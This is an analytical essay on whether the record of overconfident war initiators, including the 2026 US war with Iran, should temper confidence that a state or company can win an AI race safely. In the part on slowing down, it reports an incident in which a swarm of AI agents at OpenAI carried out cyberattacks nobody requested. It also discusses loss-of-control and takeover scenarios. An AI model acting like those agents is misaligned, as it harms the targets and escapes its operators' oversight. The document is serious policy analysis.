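# War-initiation overconfidence as evidence about beliefs in winning an AI race safely

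## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Leaders who start wars have often expected to win quickly and with tolerable losses, and have often been wrong. Some of the states and companies now competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) similarly believe that they can win and that the risk of trying is acceptable. How much should the record of those wars lower anyone's confidence in the claim about AI? The leaders' error is an example of overconfidence, which means being more certain of one's judgements, or expecting better odds of success, than results justify. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, note that researchers have offered it as an explanation for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles.

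People seldom state the claim about AI in full. In September 2026 a reporter asked US President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said that winning would help to address the risks. Two months later CBS asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, and he answered that the dangers were manageable (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Remarks like these give no probabilities and don't define winning, so they need to be broken into separate claims before anyone can compare them with what leaders believed on the eve of a war.

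### The claim to win safely

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build much more capable AI, in which each gives weight to being ahead of the others. The prize that strategists usually have in mind is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Someone who expects to win such a race safely is committed to four things:

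- they will be first;
- being first will be decisive;
- they will keep control of the AI;
- rivals will not make the attempt ruinous, for instance by starting a war to stop it.

Most of this appears in what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research, speeding up progress. They think even a small lead will then widen until nobody can catch up, and that the leader will turn it into weapons and other technology that easily neutralise every opponent. This all assumes that the operators will be able to control the AI they have built. People who share the expectations about speed and power but reject that assumption predict that humanity will lose control and face extinction or permanent disempowerment. A more sceptical group expects AI to take over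 a great deal of human work without ever letting one actor prevail over all the others. Much of the disagreement about racing is about which of the four parts to believe.

"Decisive" has a technical meaning here. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, which requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Under either definition, a country could have the best AI in the world and still lack a decisive strategic advantage if a rival could credibly threaten to answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

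Being first in an AI race is different from being decisively ahead. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not enough to gain decisive power, and that competitors don't have to stake everything on stealing the leader's advantage because they can keep developing their own strengths.

The parts about control and rivals concern what could go wrong during the race. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them any longer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list it alongside two dangers familiar from older arms races, being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war. They regard loss of control as the new danger and potentially the worst.

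Suppose now that a leader is 90 per cent sure of each part. That sounds close to certainty. If the parts are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66 per cent, which leaves roughly one chance in three that the claim fails somewhere. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole, the leader would need to be more than 97 per cent sure of every part.

Assuming that the parts are independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is probably false. If each part has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed could be as low as 60 per cent (if no two parts ever fail together) or as high as 90 per cent (if they always do). Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give reasons to think that success on one part makes success on others harder. They argue that a lead can be decisive only if capabilities jump, because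 rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. But a jump leaves the least time to work out methods of control and gives a nuclear-armed rival the strongest reason to attack before the project is finished. The rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but in that case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, thinks a big lead makes control more likely. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argues that "a healthy lead" would let the United States use some of that lead to get safety right.

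Asking the questions in order avoids the problem. How likely is this actor to be first? If it is first, how likely is its lead to be decisive? If both hold, how likely is it to keep control? If all three hold, how likely are rivals to hold back? Someone who answers 90 per cent each time is committed to 66 per cent overall, however the parts are related. Those relationships still affect the individual answers, since someone who has assumed a sudden, overwhelming lead may find it harder to defend 90 per cent for keeping control or for rivals holding back.

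The claim does not cover whether victory would be worth having. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state could avoid war, keep its AI under control and still lose its democracy to the few people who command the system.

An "acceptable" risk need not be small. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident of controlling it, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, and it rates that result as equally bad. A state that cares above all about its own survival will build the system, because 10 is less than 20. But if the true chance of control were 75 per cent, going ahead would carry a 25 per cent risk, and a state with the same values ought to stop. A fairly ordinary amount of overconfidence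 would therefore be enough to reverse the choice.

Not everyone who wants to race is confident of winning. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who hope a coalition of democracies will stay ahead generally do not predict that it will. These people take China seriously as a contender and present racing as the way to improve the odds. Evidence that leaders were too sure of victory in war is a weaker objection to someone who says "we may lose, but we have to try", although it still bears on how sure that person is of keeping control of the AI.

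### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three different errors, which Moore and Healy distinguish with the example of a student taking a ten-question quiz.

A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overrated her own performance. Moore and Healy call this overestimation, a term that also covers inflated views of one's chance of success. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has overrated herself relative to others, which is overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty, which means allowing for too narrow a range of outcomes. Researchers usually test it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the person is 90 per cent sure contains the answer. The ranges come out too narrow. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64 per cent of the empirical studies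 of overconfidence dealt with overestimation, 31 per cent with overprecision and only 5 per cent with overplacement.

A person who shows one of the three kinds of overconfidence often doesn't show the others. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate how well they did but believe they did better than others. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6 per cent on average, although the average chance in a two-person contest has to be about 50 per cent.

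Moore and Healy explain how people can misjudge their performance without being vain. A student has a rough idea of her own score on a quiz and a rougher idea of other people's, so both guesses lean towards what she expected before the quiz, and her guess about the others leans further. Suppose she expected a score of five, but the quiz was very hard and everybody got two. She might guess three for herself and four for the others. She would then have overestimated her score and also placed herself too low relative to the others, despite reasoning correctly from poor information.

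The distinction matters because different parts of the claim to win safely are open to different errors. Being first depends on how an actor compares with its rivals, so the relevant error is overplacement. An actor can fail to keep control of an AI system even without rivals, so the relevant error there is overestimation. Excessive certainty can affect any of the four parts. If controlling superintelligence is very hard, the quiz results suggest that developers would overrate their ability to control it and underrate their position in the race, and that combination would make them hurry. This is a guess by analogy, since students in a laboratory have no intelligence services, no advisers and no public to persuade.

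Li (2024), a research poster from the University of California, Berkeley, compared people's overconfidence on three different tasks: forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across the tasks, but overprecision might be, depending on how it was elicited. If that holds more widely, overprecision, or excessive certainty, is the best candidate of the three errors for one that leaders would bring to both war and an AI race. But Li tested the same people on each task, whereas the comparison between wars and AI involves different people in different institutions, so the result is only loosely relevant.

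### Calibration, base rates and reference classes

Judging whether confidence is excessive requires comparing it with results. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them. Most people are poorly calibrated when they give a range for an unknown quantity, such as the length of the Nile. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports that ranges meant to contain the truth 90 per cent of the time contain it as little as 50 per cent of the time.

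Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. A leader who gives a 90 per cent chance of victory and then loses may still have made a good forecast, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. A single war therefore cannot establish whether the person who started it was overconfident, and neither could a single AI race.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If 20 households on a street had their kitchens refitted and 15 went over budget, the base rate for going over budget is 75 per cent. A neighbour who is sure that her own refit will stay on budget needs a reason to expect a different result. Her belief that she has a good plan is not enough, because the 15 households that went over budget presumably believed the same about theirs.

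A reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable, and the choice can decide the answer. Suppose the neighbour has hired a builder who went over budget on only three of his last ten jobs. Her risk is 75 per cent based on the kitchens on her street, but 30 per cent based on the builder's record. Both figures are correct, so to choose between them she needs to know what makes kitchens go over budget, which more arithmetic won't show.

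Choosing a reference class is harder for AI, because no race to superintelligence has yet finished, so there are no past cases to count. Wars are one possibility. Others are earlier contests over technology, and business ventures, whose founders also tend to be optimistic about their chances.

People who agree on these terms can still disagree about the answer. Some think the leading states and companies are right to be confident, because they have real advantages in a contest they understand better than outsiders do. Others think the war record should lower that confidence, because leaders have so often misjudged their chances in war, even when the stakes gave them every reason to judge correctly. Still others think the war record proves little, because a lost war does not by itself prove bad judgement and an AI race may not be enough like a war for the comparison to hold.

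## The case that a leading state or company can win safely

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most detailed argument for racing in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He argues that a long American lead offers better odds than a close race, a Chinese victory or an arms control treaty, though he does not promise that the United States will win safely. Officials and company leaders have since defended parts of this case, usually with less reasoning and sometimes with more confidence.

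### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to fit a century of progress in military technology into less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

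Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. His arithmetic depends on his forecast that AI will fit a century of progress into a decade. That is ten years of progress per year, so a country two or three years ahead would have weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced. If AI only tripled the pace of military research, the same lead would be worth six to nine years. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress.

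Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power, using better sensors to find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its forces, and missile defences to stop whatever was left. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

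The next step in the argument is that a rival will pursue the same advantage. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up. It could make adequate chips, it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and it could steal American methods because the companies guarded them so poorly. He urged Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort once the Communist Party understood the stakes. He thought a treaty would not help, because if a lead of a few months might be decisive, either side could start a secret crash programme and win before the other responded.

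That leaves the lead itself as the main source of safety. With a margin of two months, Aschenbrenner expects the United States to rush from roughly human-level AI to something vastly smarter without daring to slow down. With two years, it could pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI and leave China's internal affairs alone if China accepted rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

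Aschenbrenner is most confident that being first will be decisive. He is much less sure that the United States will be first, saying it has a lead but is "screwing that up". On control, he warns of extreme risks and calls a healthy American lead "probably the safest path", but he doesn't give a probability that the safety work would succeed or explain how developers would know that six months had been long enough. He seems more worried than confident about rivals. He sees a real chance that the end of the race will coincide with a world war, and he expects strong incentives to strike first. His deal would therefore come at a dangerous time, and Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach that point without China launching a preventive war.

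His case rests on the alternatives being worse, so it is most important to check his pessimistic judgements that China will race whatever the United States does and that no treaty could hold.

### Washington's version

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The recommendation assumes that building AGI first matters a great deal. It sets a goal but does not forecast success or address how the United States would control the AGI it built or how China would react to the attempt.

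*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a 2025 opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, said the incoming administration could establish "a historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. The administration published an AI plan that year called *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues cite its stated aim of "global AI dominance". Nury Turkel, of the Hudson Institute think tank, quotes Trump as saying that the country must harness "the full power of American innovation" to secure its future.

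Those are mostly ambitions, and people can announce an ambition without thinking it likely to succeed. Trump's statements in 2026 went further. According to Rendall and colleagues, he said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," which is an unhedged prediction. He also said that whoever wins AI wins and that the dangers are manageable. Together, these remarks bring him closer than Aschenbrenner to asserting the whole claim that a leader can win safely. But he does not say how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to losing, and he does not define winning, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong.

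### Amodei's case against abstaining

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned about AI's dangers for years but builds it anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". On this view, if a careful developer drops out, others will still build AI, but without that developer's caution in the race.

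Amodei gives a further reason in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the danger depends on how people build AI, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, in which another competitor could only add another roll. In his view, a careful company can lower the danger for everyone by publishing safety methods and by making rivals compete for staff who care about safety. He calls this a "race to the top". It works best when the careful company leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

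So the company has to reduce the danger by more than it increases it by speeding up the race. Amodei's main evidence is that rivals take an interest in Anthropic's practices once they start losing recruits over them. This suggests that good practices spread, but it doesn't measure how much the company speeds up the race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a race to match them would still end in danger.

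Amodei's clearest account of why a lead would be decisive is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. It suggests that a country with powerful AI would have the equivalent of 100 million geniuses and could assign ten million of them to weapons research alone. If its opponent were three years behind, the result "could be" like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Taken literally, that is a gap of more than four centuries, whereas Aschenbrenner's arithmetic gives about 30 years. Amodei presumably meant the image loosely, but the difference shows how little even people who expect a lead to bring a great advantage agree on how much a lead of a given length would bring.

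Anthropic is fairly confident that the democracies can stay ahead, provided they restrict China's access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called that access the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes America and its allies as competing "from a position of great strength" and says their task now is largely to avoid squandering their advantage. The United States ends up 12 to 24 months ahead in the paper's favourable scenario, according to a summary by the website TokenFeed.

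Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the leader would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously produce military domination, since factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

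### The turn towards slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

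Under his plan, companies would first let in outside evaluators, then companies in democracies would coordinate their pace, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

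In November, Amodei restated his view that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He said that with the right choices, people could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

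OpenAI moved in a similar direction. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed independent auditors and shared standards that month but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

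On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as a measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and a better model has a lower score.

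OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But the document also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and says that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if a company didn't.

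### Whether these leaders are still overconfident

These leaders may not be overconfident. They have asked for limits on their own work, they changed course after alarming news, and both companies report some disadvantage as a result. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman also want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which suggests they doubt that one company can be both careful and first. If they were certain of keeping control, they would have little reason to do any of this.

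But someone can doubt their ability to control AI and still be overconfident about having enough time. Amodei would like another year or two and expects the United States to keep its lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models "several months or more" behind. With a six-month gap, China would end up six months ahead if only American companies lost a year. The United States would keep its lead only if China also slowed down, chip controls held China back, or the American slowdown lasted less than six months.

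The waiting periods have the same problem. In a scathing response titled *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of capability that worries him. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days at most, which fits inside a lead of several months but adds very little time. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days, which is roughly the time Amodei says he needs but is longer than the lead unless something also slows China.

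In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to TokenFeed. To the extent that Chinese companies progress by copying American models, a slower American leader would give them less to copy. Nobody knows how large this effect would be.

The main dispute is over how much time is enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that this probably requires an international agreement, because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an agreement, and would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Mowshowitz accepts that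 the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that people can make the risks small.

Amodei has therefore become less confident about control at the present speed, but his confidence that a lead can be kept and used well is largely unchanged. That confidence may turn out to be justified if alignment takes a year or two rather than ten, but his two essays give little reason to prefer the shorter figure. It is harder to show that Altman and Brockman make the same assumption, because they don't specify a lead, a date or a first limit.

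### Whether China is racing

The argument against abstaining is strongest if China is trying to build superintelligence first. So far the public evidence suggests that it isn't. Brookings describes China's national programmes as aimed at using AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. Chinese companies also have limited computing power because of American export controls and a shortage of capital. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

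The evidence is mixed. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence, and Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. A secret state programme would look much the same from outside, at least until it needed too many chips and too much electricity to hide easily.

The evidence counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner. He expected events such as the early automation of software engineering to make Beijing take superintelligence seriously. Amodei wrote that by June 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Months later, a Chinese race to superintelligence was still hard to detect. Aschenbrenner could reply that governments react late. He also advised preparing for an all-out Chinese effort, which might be sensible even if such an effort was unlikely.

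If China is not racing, the United States is more likely to be first and has less reason to hurry. Both points support Amodei's plan for a slowdown and weaken the case for a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues add that talk of a race could start one, since China may feel compelled to join. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chip sales to China, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

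### Public claims and private beliefs

Most of the evidence about what people believe comes from statements meant to persuade an audience, which may not reflect their actual confidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes him, describes how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, among other things. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people who promote the story believe it and that others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

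Speakers have reason to exaggerate in different ways to different audiences. A politician talking to voters gains by sounding sure of victory. A company asking Congress for export controls gains most by saying that the country is ahead but could easily lose its lead, which is close to what Chhabra told the Senate. That statement may be true, but the company would have had reason to make it even if it weren't. A government that wants China to give up has reason to sound more certain of winning than it is.

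Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than speeches, but they can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's delay may have been a sacrifice, but Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the plan, in which case the delay is weaker evidence of how much Amodei would give up for safety than it first appears.

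## The case that the record of wars should lower that confidence

Many leaders have started wars and lost them, and many others have won but suffered losses they never expected. Leaders considering an attack can consult a general staff, intelligence agencies and diplomats, and they often have months to think. They can lose power, and sometimes their lives, if they decide badly. This suggests that expertise, secret information and high stakes are not enough to make people judge their chances soundly.

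Like war leaders, the leaders of AI companies and of the governments behind them have experts, inside information and a great deal to lose. Those who press the comparison argue that these advantages did not protect war leaders from serious misjudgement, so they are not a good enough reason to trust anyone's confidence about AI, even if that confidence turns out to be right. AI leaders also have no completed race to superintelligence to learn from, whereas war leaders had centuries of earlier wars.

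Counts of past wars give some idea of how often leaders misjudged their chances, but they can't show what caused the mistakes. Whether AI leaders are liable to make the same mistakes depends on those causes.

### How often initiators win

In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut studied 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They assume that states start wars to win and treat a failure to win as a sign of misjudgement, though other scholars dispute that inference.

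Deciding who started a war is harder than it sounds. The war initiator is usually the state that first uses large-scale force, but one database looks for the first militarised action of any kind, and so lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut normally count the state that wanted to overturn the existing order. Where both sides wanted that, they count the one that first attacked in strength. They also had two databases of outcomes, which disagree. Initiators won 48 of the 79 wars according to one and 39 according to the other, or 61 and 49 per cent. Lindley and Schildkraut report the average, 55 per cent, and do the same for each period:

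| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1991 | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Initiators won far less often after 1945 than in the nineteenth century, although draws and unclear endings account for about half of the fall. Initiators won 46 per cent of the wars since 1945 that had a clear winner. There are also only 23 wars, so recoding two of them would move the win rate by nearly nine percentage points. But the decline appears under every definition of initiator and outcome that Lindley and Schildkraut tried. Their alternative definitions put the overall win rate between 46 and 62 per cent.

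They also checked whether stronger states win more often, measuring strength by military spending, troops, energy use, iron and steel output, and population. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62 per cent of the time. Those with a smaller advantage won slightly less than half of their wars, and did worse than initiators that were weaker than their targets. Much of the confidence in an American victory in AI rests on material advantages such as chips and computing power, and in war such advantages have helped less than one might expect. However, steel output and population are crude measures that barely reflect a lead in technology.

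Wang and Ray (1994), in *Beginners and Winners*, found a different trend, with initiators winning more often after 1800 than before. They looked only at wars that involved great powers, going back to 1495. Initiators won 56, 52 and 53 per cent of these wars in the first three centuries, then 74 per cent in the nineteenth century and 67 per cent in the twentieth.

The two studies disagree less about the trend than they appear to, since both show initiators winning less often in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, and only Wang and Ray have earlier data. They mainly disagree about the twentieth century, for which Wang and Ray report a win rate of 67 per cent and Lindley and Schildkraut report 43. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, since the alternatives that Lindley and Schildkraut tried give between 38 and 53 per cent. The choice of wars probably explains much of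 the rest. Great powers often attack much weaker states, while a dataset of all wars includes many between smaller countries, such as the four-day war between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969. But the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found a high win rate even for wars in general, with initiators winning 42 of 58 wars between 1815 and 1974, or 72 per cent. He took this as evidence that leaders go to war deliberately and for a purpose.

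The United States and China are great powers, so Wang and Ray's figures may apply better to them. But they would be racing each other, and a great power's record against weak opponents is a poor guide to that contest. The argument for discounting confidence also doesn't depend on the lowest estimate. Even with a 74 per cent win rate, a leader who was 90 per cent sure of victory would need some special reason for being so sure.

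None of these datasets includes the odds leaders gave themselves, so the counts can't show directly that leaders were badly calibrated. Leaders who put their chances at one in three and won a third of their wars would have been well calibrated. The evidence of overconfidence is stronger when a leader said in advance how a war would go.

### Winning and getting what one wanted

A state can also win a war without achieving what it fought for. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) cites his earlier study of wars since 1648 that involved great powers and rising powers. Initiators won about half of those wars militarily but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. If every initiator that achieved its goals also won militarily, only about half of the winners achieved their goals.

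Someone who expects to win an AI race safely could make a similar mistake. Being first to build superintelligence would be like winning on the battlefield, and it may bring neither a decisive lead nor an AI that stays under control. Lebow's figures show that, for war, leaders should estimate their chance of winning separately from their chance of getting the result they want, and that the second estimate should be a good deal lower. The figures don't show how likely the winner of an AI race would be to miss its aims.

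For the newer book, Lebow assembled 88 cases of armed force between states since 1945, grouping wars with interventions because he sees no analytical difference between them. Miscalculation occurred in nearly three-quarters of the cases, including almost all of those in which force failed, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In many cases, he found no sign that the initiator had tried to assess the balance of power.

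Lebow's figure of three-quarters covers more than overconfidence, because he counts misjudgements of an opponent's strength, determination and intentions, and sometimes of the initiator's own. He admits that such judgements are subjective and that nobody has established a benchmark for how much miscalculation is normal. He also knew how nearly all of these conflicts had ended, and it is easier to find the fatal error in a plan after it has failed. Even so, he studied the decisions as well as the results, whereas win rates measure only results.

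### From Venezuela to Iran

On 3 January 2026, American commandos captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in his compound. The operation took hours and no Americans died. On 28 February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Trump forecast that the war would last four to five weeks.

The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) reconstructs how Trump reached the decision. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, presented a plan at the White House that he and his team portrayed as almost certain to succeed. They said bombing would destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks and leave the government too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, the sea lane that carried about a fifth of the world's oil. They also said Iranians would rise up and a secular leader could take over. Trump replied that it sounded good to him.

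American intelligence analysts examined the plan overnight. They thought the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbours, but they considered the uprising and the change of government detached from reality. The director of the CIA called those parts "farcical". Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the first two aims.

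General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned Trump that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz and that a major campaign would drain American stocks of weapons. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably give in before closing the strait, and that the US military could handle it if Iran tried. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew things would be all right, Trump said, "Because it always is."

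Iran didn't give in. It fired missiles and drones at American bases, Arab capitals and Israeli cities. A few cheap drone strikes near the strait convinced insurers and shipping companies that it was unsafe, and tanker traffic almost stopped.

The American forces did much of what their commanders had said they could do. They and the Israelis killed Iran's supreme leader, quickly won control of the air and destroyed most of Iran's navy. But *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (Price, 2026) found several of the original aims unfulfilled at the end of August. Iran could still launch attacks. About 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, which it might use for a bomb, probably lay buried under three bombed sites. Reopening the strait, which was open when the war began, had become one of the main aims.

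Attempts to end the war had also failed. In June Trump signed an agreement at Versailles that allowed 60 days to reach a final settlement. In July the United States reimposed a blockade of Iranian ports after Iran attacked commercial ships. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a settlement, as Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) reports. By September the United States had weakened Iran's control of the strait, and the blockade had almost shut down Iran's oil exports, but PBS News' *The U.S. has made progress in reopening the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) still described the war as far from over.

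The war with Iran was still going on 3 December. That day Iran said another tanker had hit a mine in the Strait of Hormuz, and the US military said its blockade had turned back or redirected 163 ships, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump wrote that the United States had won in Venezuela "in one day" and could end the war very quickly.

By then the war had lasted 278 days, eight to ten times as long as he had forecast. A simple base rate would have given him reason to doubt the forecast. Free Range Statistics' *Durations of wars* (2026) calculates that the median war between states from 1823 to 2003 lasted 139 days, and that only about a third ended within 74. A war of four or five weeks would have been unusually short. (These comparisons count the months of blockade and partial ceasefire as war.)

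The United States may yet get much of what it wants, so it is too early to call the war a defeat. Accounts of the decision also rely heavily on anonymous officials who spoke after the trouble had started, when they had an incentive to say they had had doubts. The White House says it had always planned for a closure of the strait. If so, Trump went to war knowing the main danger and thinking it unlikely or manageable. That would make the case more relevant to AI, where leaders also know the main dangers and say they can manage them.

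### Why an easy victory can mislead

Monica Duffy Toft, who studies international security at Tufts University, blames the misjudgement of Iran on the success in Venezuela. "Clean victories are dangerous teachers," she writes, because they make leaders expect the next opponent to be as manageable as the last. She describes a "hubris/humility index", which rises as leaders overrate their own abilities, underrate the adversary's and dismiss uncertainty. These three errors resemble the three kinds of overconfidence that Moore and Healy distinguish, although Toft's index is a teaching device and she gives no way to measure it.

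She also invokes availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. There is good evidence of this in Trump's case. To Vima's *Behind Trump's public bravado on the war* reports that he told advisers to look at how quickly they had "won" in Venezuela. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, dismissed fears for the oil market because prices had barely moved during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. But in that earlier war, Iran's leaders had not been fighting for survival in the same way, and they had not tried to close the strait.

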